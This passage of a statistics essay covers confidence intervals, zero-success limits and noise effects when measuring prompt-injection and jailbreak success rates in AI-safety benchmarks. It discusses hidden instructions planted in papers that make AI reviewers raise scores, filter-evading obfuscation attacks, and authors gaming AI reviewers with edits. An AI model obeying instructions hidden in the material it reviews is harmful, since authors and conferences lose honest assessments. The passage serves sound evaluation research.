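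The Wilson interval's coverage is very good on average but drops sharply when the true rate is extremely close to 0% or 100%, falling to 83.8% at one point even in very large samples. With eight cases, a single success puts the lower Wilson limit at 2.24%. If the true rate is 2.2%, any study with at least one success gives an interval that excludes it, so coverage is about 84%. A developer who wants to claim that attacks almost never work therefore has some reason to prefer the wider Clopper–Pearson interval. Wilson is the better choice for a rate like Llama's 37.5%.

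Bowyer and colleagues applied this argument to language model testing, where many benchmarks have only tens or hundreds of questions. In their simplest simulation, a model answers each question independently, with the same fixed probability of being correct. They drew 100 such probabilities at random between 0 and 1. For each probability, they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), 80,000 tests in all, and counted how often each method's interval contained the true probability.

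The normal-approximation intervals were too narrow. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, so they missed it 1.5 times as often as they should. Intervals from the bootstrap, a resampling method, also fell well short of their target coverage. The Wilson and uniform-prior Bayesian intervals stayed close to the target even for small tests, and Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals, both of which take a few lines of code.

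Most of the shortfall comes from tests in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong, because the Wald interval then has no width. When the true rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, every possible number of correct answers is equally likely. A test of three questions has four possible scores, so half of the simulated tests end in one of these two results. The share is 18% for ten questions and 2% for 100. At 100 questions, these tests account for nearly two percentage points of the 2.5-point shortfall.

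The 92.5% is therefore an average over true rates from 0% to 100%. The Wald interval does much worse near either end of that range than in the middle, and attack success rates are often near an end.

The simulation also favours the Bayesian method, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes, which guarantees that its intervals have the right coverage. In an appendix, they also drew the true rates from other distributions, such as one concentrated around high success rates, and fixed them at 50%, 80% and 95%. The mismatch made the Bayesian intervals too wide for small tests, which is a cautious error, and the excess shrank quickly as the number of questions grew. Bayesian coverage generally did not fall below that of the normal approximation. The recommendation seems sound, though the main simulation makes the Bayesian method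 look slightly better than it would on real attacks.

The simulations also included grouped questions. The Wilson interval no longer works for these, because related cases carry less information than the same number of independent ones.

### Why the bootstrap fails when every case agrees

The bootstrap is popular because it gives a confidence interval for almost any statistic without needing a formula for the interval. The tester draws n cases at random from the n observed cases, putting each one back before the next draw, so some cases appear more than once and others not at all. The tester computes the rate in this new sample, then repeats the process thousands of times. The interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting rates.

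For three successes in eight cases, a bootstrap with a very large number of resamples gives a confidence interval of 12.5% to 75%. Both limits are multiples of 12.5% because each resample has eight cases. About 2.3% of resamples contain no successes, just under the 2.5% that the method cuts off at the bottom. With only a few hundred resamples, random variation can raise that share above 2.5%, so the lower limit may be 0% in one run and 12.5% in the next.

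If the attack succeeded in all eight cases, every bootstrap resample would contain eight successes, and the interval would be a single point at 100% however many resamples were drawn. The bootstrap uses the observed cases as a stand-in for the whole population, and those cases include no failures. The Wald interval also shrinks to a single point, because it estimates variability from the same sample, in which every result was identical. The Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals avoid this by including the true rates that could plausibly have produced eight successes in a row. A true rate of 90% would do so 43% of the time, so both intervals include it.

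Bowyer and colleagues also found such zero-width error bars on real data. Both the bootstrap and the normal approximation produced them for some models on a 15-problem mathematics competition.

*AttackEval* (Wang, 2026) tests prompt injection with ten categories of attack, each containing 25 prompts. Wang runs every prompt against no defence and against three increasingly strict filters, and an attack succeeds if the prompt gets past the filter. Wang computes 95% bootstrap intervals from 200 resamples for every combination of category and filter, which is more than many papers on attacks do.

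With 25 prompts, each prompt changes the success rate by four percentage points. The most successful category, obfuscation (disguising the instruction by encoding it), got past the strictest filter with 19 of 25 prompts (76%, Wilson interval 57% to 89%). This was one prompt more than against the middle filter (72%), an increase Wang attributes to a blind spot in the stricter one. But by Wang's description, the strictest filter adds a check to those of the middle one, so it should never pass a prompt that the middle one blocks. The extra success looks more like a quirk of the simulation than a finding about defences.

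Wang also ranks the ten categories by their success against the strictest filter. Five of the nine pairs of neighbouring categories in that ranking differ by one prompt.

With no defence, all ten categories have a success rate of exactly 100%, and the bootstrap interval has no width. That is correct in this case, because Wang counts any prompt that gets past the defence as a success. Without a defence, every prompt succeeds by definition, so the rate cannot vary by chance.

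*LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injection in long documents, reports rates of 1.00 for six handwritten attacks on a paper-review task, compared with 0.03 with no attack. These rates were measured on one set of inputs, and another set could have included a failure. A Wald or bootstrap interval for a rate of 1.00 would be a single point, which would wrongly imply that the rate has no uncertainty.

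AttackEval's most striking number has no sampling interval at all. Wang reports that obfuscation combined with emotional manipulation succeeds 97.6% of the time against the strictest filter. No set of 25 prompts could give that rate, because 24 successes would be 96% and 25 would be 100%. Wang calculated it from the two separate rates, 76% and 44%, with a formula that treats the attacks as independent and then adds a "synergy bonus":

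0.76 + 0.44 − (0.76 × 0.44) + bonus = 0.976

Without the bonus, the result is 86.6%, so the bonus adds 11 points. The main uncertainty is whether the formula is right, and resampling prompts can't settle that. Wang would have to run the combined attack to find out.

### Does a fixed benchmark need an interval?

Some researchers object that benchmark results don't need confidence intervals. A benchmark is a fixed list of cases, they argue, and the tester ran every one, so the result is a complete count, like an election result.

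The objection can be stated mathematically. If a tester draws n cases without replacement from a finite population of N, the usual variance of the rate is multiplied by (N − n)/(N − 1). When n equals N, this factor is zero and there is no sampling error. But the factor stays close to 1 until the tester has drawn much of the population. For example, if Llama would have rated 80 ICLR 2025 submissions low and the study included eight of them, the standard error would be only about 5% smaller than the usual formula gives.

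Whether the objection holds therefore depends on which population the tester wants to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider universe of similar questions. According to *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the publication, the simple interval based on the standard error is too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy. Two models can also differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly on the wider universe.

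Almost everyone who reads an attack success rate wants to know whether the model will follow instructions hidden in new papers. The eight papers are then a sample, and the rate needs a confidence interval. The objectors are right that a claim about only the benchmark, such as "The attack raised three of these eight scores in this run," needs no interval.

Even for a fixed benchmark, the interval disappears only if the system gives the same result every time. Let p_i be the probability that the attack succeeds on case i in any one run, and let V be the variance of these probabilities across the cases. The binomial variance then splits into two parts:

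p(1 − p)/n = [p(1 − p) − V]/n + V/n

The first part comes from running the same cases again, and the second comes from the choice of cases. If three of Llama's papers would always rise and the other five never would, the first part is zero, and the objectors are right that the benchmark result is exact. If each of the eight had a 37.5% chance of rising, the second part is zero. Another run on the same papers could then easily give one success or five, and the standard error would be the full 17 points. A single run can't distinguish these situations, because both can produce three out of eight. A temperature of 0 makes the first situation more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

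Keller and colleagues estimate both kinds of variation for ordinary benchmarks. NIST gives the example of two tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems, on which a set of models averaged about 83%. On the task about simple tables, models were fairly consistent on any given question but did much better on some questions than others. They were less consistent on the same question when judging whether logical statements are valid, and their performance varied less between questions.

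These estimates come from generalized linear mixed models, which assign a difficulty to each question and an ability to each AI model and fit them all together. In data from 22 models on three benchmarks, this often gave narrower intervals than the simple methods. A similar approach could help with small susceptible bases, since eleven other models reviewed Llama's eight papers and their results give some information about how easy each paper is to promote. But the method needs further assumptions about how difficulty and ability combine, and with eight papers the answer would depend heavily on them.

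### Errors that the interval leaves out

For Llama at ICLR 2025, the Wilson interval of 14% to 69% applies only to the rate at which one hidden instruction, in one position, raises the scores of papers that Llama rates low, if those papers come from the same kind of sample. The interval also treats the number of low-rated papers as fixed at eight, although another sample of 298 papers might have contained five or twelve.

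First, the intervals don't account for unrepresentative cases. The few papers that Llama rated low come from a sample tilted toward accepted papers, so they may differ from the weak papers that make up much of a real conference's submissions. If those weak papers are easier to promote, the true rate for a conference could be above 69% even without bad luck in the sampling. Similarly, Wang sensibly wrote AttackEval's prompts to be varied and to resemble known attacks, but they are not a random sample of what attackers send, and the interval is calculated as if they were.

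A confidence interval also doesn't account for attacks that nobody tried. In a side experiment on Gemini-3-Flash, Li and colleagues found that the location of the hidden instruction affected its success, while repeating it had no clear effect. A rate measured at one location can therefore understate what an attacker could achieve by testing several and keeping the best. The upper limit of 69% applies only to the attack in the study, and a stronger attack could exceed it.

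The system under test can also be unrepresentative. Wang tests a set of rules that imitates an email assistant and its filters, and acknowledges that real models may respond inconsistently to different wordings of the same request. Testing more prompts would narrow the confidence intervals around the simulation's success rates, but would not bring those rates closer to a real assistant's.

The interval also does not correct for any successes that would have happened without the attack. If the no-attack rate is 3%, as on *LongPIBench*'s paper-review task, these could make up more than half of a measured success rate of 5%.

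Adding more cases does not reduce any of these errors. With 8,000 low-rated papers and the same 37.5% success rate, the interval would extend only about one percentage point in each direction, but the result would still come from one instruction, in one position, on papers chosen in the same way.

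## What zero successes or a perfect score can show

Six entries in the main table of Li and colleagues are 0.0%, and three of them show how much the number of papers behind a zero can vary. Llama-3.3-70B never listed fewer weaknesses under attack at ICLR 2023 (0 of 10 papers) or ICLR 2025 (0 of 8), and GPT-5.4-mini never promoted a paper to 8 or above at ICLR 2025 (0 of 298). These counts are reconstructed. None of the three zeros can be a success rate rounded down, because even one paper in 298 would appear as 0.3%.

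The Wald interval and the bootstrap both shrink to a point here, but the exact upper limit is easy to derive. If the attack succeeds on each case with probability p, independently, it fails on all n cases with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the value of p at which that probability has fallen to α, the risk of error that the tester accepts:

(1 − p)^n = α, so p = 1 − α^(1/n)

This is the Clopper–Pearson upper limit for zero successes. Setting α to 0.05 gives a one-sided 95% limit, and setting it to 0.025 gives the upper limit of a two-sided 95% interval, which is higher. No rate can fall below 0%, which is a good reason to put the whole 5% at the upper end, but a reader comparing a zero with the usual two-sided intervals needs the two-sided limit.

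| Outcome | Count | One-sided 95% upper limit | Two-sided 95% upper limit | Rule of three (3/n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, fewer weaknesses, ICLR 2023 | 0 of 10 | 25.9% | 30.8% | 30.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, fewer weaknesses, ICLR 2025 | 0 of 8 | 31.2% | 36.9% | 37.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, promoted to 8 or above, ICLR 2025 | 0 of 298 | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.0% |

The last column is a shortcut for the one-sided limit. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so p ≈ 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" for doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* in 1983. A review of drug-safety methods, *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

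Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a major blood-vessel injury. The upper limit on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12% across the series.

Eypasch and colleagues recommend the 3/n rule only for more than 30 cases. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies* (Browne and Eddings, 2002) is a pair of letters to a statistics journal. In it, Browne calculates that 3/n is at least 20% too high for fewer than nine cases, 7.8% too high for 20 and over 2% too high for 80. He suggests using 3/(n + 1.7) instead, which gives 30.9% for eight cases, close to the exact 31.2%.

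Browne prints the exact formula for the upper limit with 0.95 where 0.05 should be. For eight failures in eight cases, his version would give an upper limit of 0.6%. But at a true rate of 0.6%, eight failures in a row would happen about 95% of the time, so they give little reason to rule out rates just above it.

The same calculation applies to a perfect score with successes and failures swapped, which gives a lower limit of α^(1/n). Three results that are all printed as 100.0% have different two-sided lower limits. Llama's scores rose in 10 of 10 cases at ICLR 2023, for a lower limit of 69.2%, and in 20 of 20 at NeurIPS 2022, for a lower limit of 83.2%. In Li and colleagues' side experiment, the strongest of five wordings raised every low score that Gemini-3-Flash had given (79 of 79, a reconstructed count), for a lower limit of 95.4%.

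*NetInjectBench* (2026), a test of prompt injection against agents that manage computer networks, reports a zero result properly and briefly. Its strictest defence allowed unsafe actions in 0 of 240 attack scenarios, and the paper gives this count with an upper Wilson limit of 1.58%.

### The upper limit is not an estimate

Eypasch and colleagues point out that a small series has a higher upper limit than a large one even when the true risk is the same, so Llama's limit of 36.9% does not mean that the attack probably softens a third of its reviews. At NeurIPS 2022, four of Llama's 20 low-rated papers drew fewer weaknesses under attack. If the true rate were 20% in every round, zero in eight would happen 17% of the time and zero in ten 11% of the time, so neither result alone is good evidence of a change. Both would happen together only about 2% of the time, but that calculation treats the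 20% rate as known, and 20 papers are too few to estimate it precisely.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show how the rule-of-three limit can mislead when used as an estimate. Smith's newborn daughter was the first to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. If the false-positive rate were zero, she would certainly have the disorder. If it were 3 in 13,000, the rule-of-three limit, her chance of having it would be 1.8%. Winkler and colleagues put her chance at 5.3%, using their own estimate of the false-positive rate, which drew on medical experts' advice. The limit's higher false-positive rate made the disease look less likely, so using it was not the cautious choice.

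They recommend a Bayesian analysis with an informed prior, partly because vague priors give different results when there are no successes. For Llama's three successes in eight, the uniform and Jeffreys priors gave nearly the same interval. For zero in eight, 95% of the probability lies below 28.3% under the uniform prior and below 20.8% under the Jeffreys prior. Priors that put even more weight near 0% and 100% can bring this upper limit arbitrarily close to zero.

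In their main example, a new contrast agent for X-rays caused no serious reactions in 167 patients, and doctors already knew that the old agent caused them in about 15 of every 10,000. A tester with a new attack and a new model rarely has such a baseline. Without one, it is sensible to report the exact limit, provided nobody treats it as the likely rate.

### How far a clean result should move a belief

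Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, takes a different approach to zeros. This July preprint comes from the research group of APIsec, a security company, and concerns red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker. Kaur compares two hypotheses about a model. Under elevated risk, it produces harmful output on a share p_u of prompts. Under acceptable risk, the share is p_s = r × p_u, where r is usually 0.5. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is its probability under elevated risk divided by its probability under acceptable risk:

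Λ₀ = [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n

Multiplying the prior odds of elevated risk by Λ₀ gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence of safety.

Kaur's main example compares harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05% on 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests. A model with the higher rate would produce no harmful responses 59% of the time, and one with the lower rate 77% of the time, so the ratio of the first probability to the second is 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely beforehand would still assign a 44% chance to the higher rate after a test with no harmful responses.

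Solving for n gives the number of clean prompts needed to bring the ratio down to a target τ:

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)] ≈ −ln τ / [p_u(1 − r)]

When the harm rates being compared are 1% and 0.5%, halving the odds takes 138 prompts and cutting them tenfold takes 458. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, those numbers rise to 1,386 and 4,602. Kaur derives τ from how bad each kind of error is. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay needs a τ of 0.01, which takes 915 prompts when the higher rate is 1% and 92,097 when it is 0.01%.

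Kaur also uses a simpler standard, which requires enough prompts that a model with harm rate p would have less than a 5% chance of producing no harmful results. For a 1% harm rate, this takes 299 prompts, one more than GPT-5.4-mini's 298 papers. The standard is equivalent to requiring the exact upper limit to be below p. It is weaker than it sounds. A model with a 0.5% harm rate would produce no harmful results on 299 prompts only 22% of the time, so passing multiplies the odds of a 0.5% rate over a 1% rate by only about 4.5.

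For very rare harms, the ratio stays close to 1 at any practical test size. If 100,000 prompts is the most anyone can run, finding zero successes reduces the odds by less than half when the elevated rate is below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur does not claim that any particular harm is this rare, because the rates for the most catastrophic harms are largely unmeasured.

A single failure has its own likelihood ratio, Λ₁ = (1/r) × [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^(n−1). In the 520-prompt example it is 1.54, which moves the odds further than the clean sheet's 0.77. The two carry equal weight when p_u is about

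ln(1/r) / [2n(1 − r)]

or 0.133% for 520 prompts with r at 0.5. Below that rate one failure outweighs a clean sheet, and above it the clean sheet is the stronger evidence. Kaur offers this as a corrective to critics who consider safety benchmarks nearly worthless.

Kaur notes that above twice the crossing rate, even a single harmful output favours the safer hypothesis. At 1%, the dangerous model would average 5.2 harmful outputs in 520 prompts and the safer one 2.6. Getting exactly one is about seven times more likely with the safer model than with the dangerous one, and getting none is about 14 times more likely. No harmful outputs "outweighs" one there only in the sense that both results point towards safety and the first does so more strongly.

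### Sharper tests need fewer trials

The harm rates in these formulas depend on the test as well as the model. Kaur therefore replaces them with q₁ and q₀, the chances that a given procedure elicits harm from an unsafe model and a safe one, respectively. The ratio after n trials without harm becomes [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]^n.

Suppose a team of experts would break an unsafe model in 90% of campaigns and a safe one in 10%. A failed campaign is then one ninth as likely if the model is unsafe as if it is safe (0.1/0.9). An ordinary benchmark with harm rates of 0.1% for the unsafe model and 0.05% for the safe one would need about 4,400 prompts, all without a harmful response, to provide as much evidence of safety. But if the team would break the safe model 85% of the time, even five failed campaigns would provide slightly less evidence than that one failure. If it would break both models equally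 often, its failures would provide none. These rates are illustrative, and Kaur has not measured them for any real procedure.

A trial in this calculation is a whole campaign, so an expert who sends a hundred probes, adjusting each one to the last reply, has run one trial. To measure q₁, testers need a positive control, which is a model they know can produce the harm. Kaur finds that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their tests succeed on them.

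The AI-reviewer study has an approximate positive control. At ICLR 2025, the same hidden instruction promoted 25.8% of GPT-4o-mini's low-rated papers. If GPT-5.4-mini were equally easy to influence, the chance of seeing no promotions in just 11 papers would be less than 4%, yet there were none in 298. The comparison is imperfect because the two rates cover different papers, but the instruction's success on another model makes its failure here more informative.

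### Eight test suites

Kaur applied these calculations to eight evaluation suites, five of which are named in the text. The table uses Kaur's formulas, and some entries are new calculations based on the suite's size.

| Suite | Prompts | Chance of a clean sheet at a true rate of 1% | Chance of a clean sheet at a true rate of 0.1% | One-sided 95% upper limit after a clean sheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
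| XSTest | 250 | 8.1% | 77.9% | 1.19% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 4.3% | 73.1% | 0.95% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 1.8% | 67.0% | 0.75% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.5% | 59.4% | 0.57% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 0.0% | 12.2% | 0.14% |

Seven of the eight suites have the 299 prompts needed at 1%. None has the 2,995 needed at 0.1%.

Comparing two models takes many more prompts than bounding one model's rate. Kaur simulated how often each suite would detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. The detection rate was 15% for XSTest, 19% for HarmBench, 23% for AdvBench and 59% for SafetyBench. Detecting the fall 80% of the time would take about 3,679 prompts per model with a one-sided test.

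Kaur assumed the harm rates and applied the same ones to all eight suites, so only the number of prompts distinguishes one suite from another in this audit. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests that test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice quiz, so a perfect score on either would not bound the rate of harmful output. Kaur acknowledges both problems. The audit gives the best resolution that a test of each size could have, which is useful to know before running one, but it doesn't measure how good the suites are.

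### Independent trials, a fixed attack and a fixed scoring rule

All these limits assume independent trials. Benchmark authors often write many prompts from a few templates, and a model that refuses one version will tend to refuse the others. In the extreme case, if 520 prompts consisted of 52 requests, each worded ten ways, and all ten wordings of a request gave the same result, there would be only 52 independent trials. The upper limit after zero successes would then be 5.6% instead of 0.57%.

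Like other intervals, these limits hold only for the attack the tester ran. Li and colleagues' five wordings, for example, raised between 37% and 100% of the same 79 scores. Kaur makes the more general point that a clean result on one distribution of prompts puts no upper limit on the harm rate under another unless something links the two. Kaur found that AdvBench and HarmBench prompts resemble one another about three times as closely as they resemble 9,089 real chatbot messages. But those messages came from ordinary users, and the benchmarks may be much closer to what attackers send.

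The scoring rule matters just as much. For GPT-5.4-mini at ICLR 2025, the success rate is 0.0% if success means promotion to 8, 8.7% if it means any rise in score, and 38.3% if it means fewer listed weaknesses. In *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026), two judges score the same 14,560 prompt-injection runs. Their counts of full successes are close, at 819 and 772, but including partial successes gives 1,117 for one judge and 1,832 for the other. In Kaur's results, the scoring rule is part of the definition of the harm rate. The rate is higher under a stricter judge that also flags borderline outputs, so finding no harm in a sample of the same size can therefore be more informative.

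A judge can also miss successes. When a study reports no cases of a harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises checking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they studied and for how long. If a judge catches only half of all successes, the upper limit on the true rate after zero successes in 298 cases doubles from 1.0% to 2.0%.

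### Showing that a failure is rare, and showing that it is possible

A tester needs 299 cases without a success to claim that an attack succeeds less than 1% of the time, but only one reproducible success to claim that it can succeed.

Kaur analyses the second claim with a separate pair of hypotheses, that the model can produce the harmful output under some procedure or that it cannot under any. If a procedure has a probability ε of reporting a reproduced success that isn't real, such a report multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 1/ε, or by 20 when ε is 5%. A clean benchmark result hardly changes those odds when the harm is rare, because a capable model would probably have produced one too. Kaur warns against comparing 1/ε with the 0.77 from the earlier example to make failures look far more informative than clean results, since the two ratios concern different pairs of hypotheses.

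GPT-5.4 had one promotion among 292 papers at NeurIPS 2022. If it is real, the hidden instruction can make the model give a paper an 8, however many other papers are not promoted. But the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the promotion rate runs from about 0.01% to 1.9%. GPT-5.4-mini had no promotions among 298 papers at ICLR 2025, which is compatible with a rate as high as 1.2%, so its true rate could be higher than GPT-5.4's.

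False alarms are the main threat to a claim that rests on one success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the probability of at least one false success as 1 − (1 − f)^K, where f is the judge's false-positive rate and K is the number of responses it scores, assuming independent errors. If f is 1%, a judge that scores 298 failed attacks has a 95% chance of reporting at least one success. Comparing two ratings doesn't require a judge to interpret a response, but a rating that changes between runs can produce the same false alarm. Li and colleagues report one rating per paper with the instruction and one without, so both ratings still need to be repeated to check GPT-5.4's single promotion.

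## When noise decides which cases count as susceptible or successful

In most studies, a single clean run decides whether a case enters the susceptible base. If the system's results vary between runs, some cases get in because of one unusually low score, and they will tend to score higher next time whether or not anyone attacks them. This effect, called regression to the mean, occurs because a score depends partly on the case and partly on luck. The lowest scores are more likely to reflect bad luck, which usually doesn't repeat.

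In the simplest model, the expected second score is

average + ρ × (first score − average)

where ρ is the correlation between two runs on the same cases. If ρ is 1, low scores stay exactly as low. If ρ is 0, the group chosen for its low scores returns all the way to the average.

### Ten rises from an attack that does nothing

A hypothetical AI reviewer rates 300 papers, each of which has an independent 3.3% chance of scoring below 8 on any run, whatever its quality. About ten papers score below 8 on the clean run and form the base for the success rate. The tester then adds a hidden instruction, which has no effect on the ratings, and runs all the papers again. Each of the ten now has a 96.7% chance of scoring 8 or more, so on average about 97% of the base rises. There is a 71% chance that all ten rise, in which case the tester reports a 100% success rate for an ineffective attack.

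Now suppose the reviewer always gives the same paper the same rating. Ten weak papers score below 8 without the instruction, and all ten rise when the tester adds it, so the attack caused every rise. For both reviewers, the published figures would be 3.3% of papers below 8 and 100% of those raised, which are also the figures for Llama-3.3-70B at ICLR 2023.

A second clean run would distinguish the two reviewers. The steady reviewer would mark down the same ten papers again, while the noisy one would mark down about ten papers, nearly all of them different from the first ten. The expected number of papers that the noisy reviewer marks down both times is 300 × 0.033², or about 0.33.

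The attacked run can also reveal, without extra runs, an attack that does nothing. If the instruction has no effect on the noisy reviewer, nine or ten of the 290 papers that started at 8 or above will fall below 8. Few would fall if the instruction worked. Counting these papers can't show that the ten papers in the base were really weak, because a working attack would also hide the reviewer's noise.

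### What the AI-reviewer results rule out

Li and colleagues report only one set of AI reviews of the clean papers. They used a temperature of 0, which should keep noise low, but they don't measure how much remains.

The results limit how much noise can explain. At ICLR 2025, only three of Llama's eight low-rated papers rose under attack. If those low ratings had been due only to noise, nearly all eight should have risen, and the chance of three or fewer rising would have been less than one in a million. So Llama's low ratings persist to some extent. More generally, noise alone can't raise more papers than noise and the attack raise together, unless the attack's instruction makes the model harsher on some papers.

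This helps interpret the ten out of ten at ICLR 2023, which used the same rating scale. If noise alone raised the ratings of 37.5% of low-rated papers, ten out of ten would happen about once in 18,000 studies. Even if noise raised the ratings of 75.5% of them, the upper Clopper–Pearson limit for three of eight, it would happen only 6% of the time. Assuming Llama was about as noisy in both rounds, the instruction probably raised the ratings of most of those ten papers.

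The 37.5% for ICLR 2025 is much less reliable. Suppose Llama always rates five of the 298 papers below 8, and each of the other 293 has a 1% chance of being rated below 8 on any run. About three of those 293 will get a low rating, bringing the number of low-rated papers to eight, and those three will almost certainly be rated 8 or higher on the next run. About three of the eight ratings, or 37.5%, would then rise without any attack.

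If T of N papers are reliably low and each of the others slips with probability f, the accidental share of the base is roughly

(N − T)f / [T + (N − T)f]

In this example, 1% noise would make 37% of Llama's base accidental, but less than 1% of the base for GPT-4o-mini, which rated 178 papers low in the same round. A lenient reviewer's base is therefore both small and easily contaminated, because noise could add some of the many papers the reviewer rates highly.

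Temperature 0 may protect such a base less than one would expect. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, notes that the variation left at temperature 0 is concentrated in the few items where the model's two options are nearly tied. A paper that Llama could rate either 6 or 8 is such an item. Li and colleagues don't report how many papers in each base had a clean rating of 6, so we can't tell how many were borderline.

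When a model resists the attack, noise can still inflate the success rate, even if it doesn't affect which papers are in the base. GPT-5.4-mini rated all 298 papers below 8 at ICLR 2025, so noise had no part in choosing its base. But the score-up rate counts rises and ignores falls. GPT-5.4 had rates of 13.0%, 8.0% and 7.3% in the three rounds, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had 10.0%, 13.3% and 8.8%. If a second clean review changed 16% of ratings, half up and half down, an attack with no effect would have a success rate of 8%. The rates observed for these two models might therefore be entirely noise. That would strengthen Li and colleagues' conclusion that the GPT-5 family is resistant, but it would leave little evidence that the instruction affects these models' ratings.

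The study seems to run one attack condition twice, since both the main test and the side experiment on Gemini-3-Flash put the same instruction at the top of ICLR 2023 papers. In the main test, 73.3% of low-rated papers reportedly rose and 69.4% were promoted, compared with 73.4% and 67.1% in the side experiment. The agreement is reassuring, but this is not a proper repeat because the bases seem to differ (about 88 papers and 79, respectively). The released model outputs are enough to count the papers whose ratings fell under attack, but measuring the noise directly requires new clean reviews.

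### How much AI reviews change between runs

Recent studies have repeated identical requests at temperature 0. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a study of randomness in jailbreak tests, sent each prompt ten times. The responses matched character for character 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), the number of distinct outputs was about 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o-mini and 9% for the small Llama 3.1 8B. Haiku and GPT-4o-mini are among Li and colleagues' twelve reviewers. However, these figures measure changes in wording, and a review's wording can change slightly without changing its rating.

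*PromptResponse* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Atil and colleagues, who ran five models on eight tasks under settings meant to remove randomness and found that accuracy still varied by up to 15% between runs.

Ratings of papers vary quite a lot at higher temperatures. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) had GPT-4o-mini rate 11,513 ICLR 2025 submissions three times each from their titles and abstracts, at a temperature of 0.3. The intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of score variation that comes from differences between papers, was 0.417. If we use this as ρ in the formula above, a paper that scores two points below average on one run should score only about 0.8 points below average on the next, a gain of about 1.2 points with no attack.

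Leniency may be part of the reason. In a smaller sample of 232 papers, the same method scored 97% between 6 and 8, although human scores ranged from 1 to 10. When a reviewer gives most papers similar scores, even modest noise accounts for much of the difference between them.

*Style over Substance?* (2026), a study of how writing style affects AI reviewers, had each model review ten papers ten times. The standard deviation of scores for the same paper was about 0.5 rating points for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two others, 0.85 for GLM4.7 and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. A reviewer that picks at random between two neighbouring whole numbers, with equal chances, has a standard deviation of 0.5, and its second rating will be higher than its first a quarter of the time. That rate is well above the 7% to 13% for the resistant models, though Li and colleagues' ratings may have been less noisy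 because they used a temperature of 0.

Some evidence suggests that noise is less of a problem. *APRES* (2026), which describes a system for reviewing and revising papers, reports that committees of AI reviewers agree with themselves on a second run more than human committees agree with each other. Human committees are a weak standard of comparison, though, because in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment one committee rejected about half the papers that another accepted. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026), a study of authors who polish a paper's presentation to please AI reviewers, used three reviews per paper to check the noise and concluded that the score gains far exceeded it. This is a good check on an average gain across many papers, but it wouldn't be enough for a few papers chosen for their low scores, because the noise in those scores is mostly downward.

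### A study with a clean re-run

In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) tested whether authors could raise AI review scores by repeatedly editing a paper in response to the reviews. They used 984 submissions to ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers for language-technology conferences. An AI model reviewed and edited each paper over ten rounds. As a control, the model also reviewed the unedited papers ten times. The table compares the last score with the first.

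| Condition | Score rose (%) | Score fell (%) | Rises minus falls (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 27.1 | 28.2 | −1.0 |
| Cosmetic edits only | 36.0 | 22.4 | 13.6 |
| Any edits, including made-up evidence | 35.6 | 28.5 | 7.1 |

According to the abstract, this gaming can be effective and raised the scores of 36% of papers. But 27% rose with no edits, so only about nine percentage points exceed what a re-run would produce. Without this control, a reader would probably attribute the full 36% to the edits.

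Counting only the scores that rose can hide how many fell. In the table, cosmetic and unrestricted edits raised the scores of almost the same share of papers, but many more papers scored lower after unrestricted edits. The net gain from cosmetic edits was nearly twice as large.

Hatzel and colleagues also ran four open-weight models, including Llama-3.3-70B, three times on each paper at a temperature of 1.0. The three scores were not all the same for 40.5% of papers, but the models' mean error and their correlation with human scores had standard deviations of only about 0.02 between runs. A study's summary statistics can therefore be very stable while individual papers move in and out of its susceptible base.

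### Separating the attack from the noise

The most direct remedy is to copy this control and run the clean papers again. Let r₁ and r₂ be a paper's ratings on two clean runs. The base L contains the papers with r₁ < 8, and the tester calculates two rates over it:

- u_attack = share of L with r_inj > r₁
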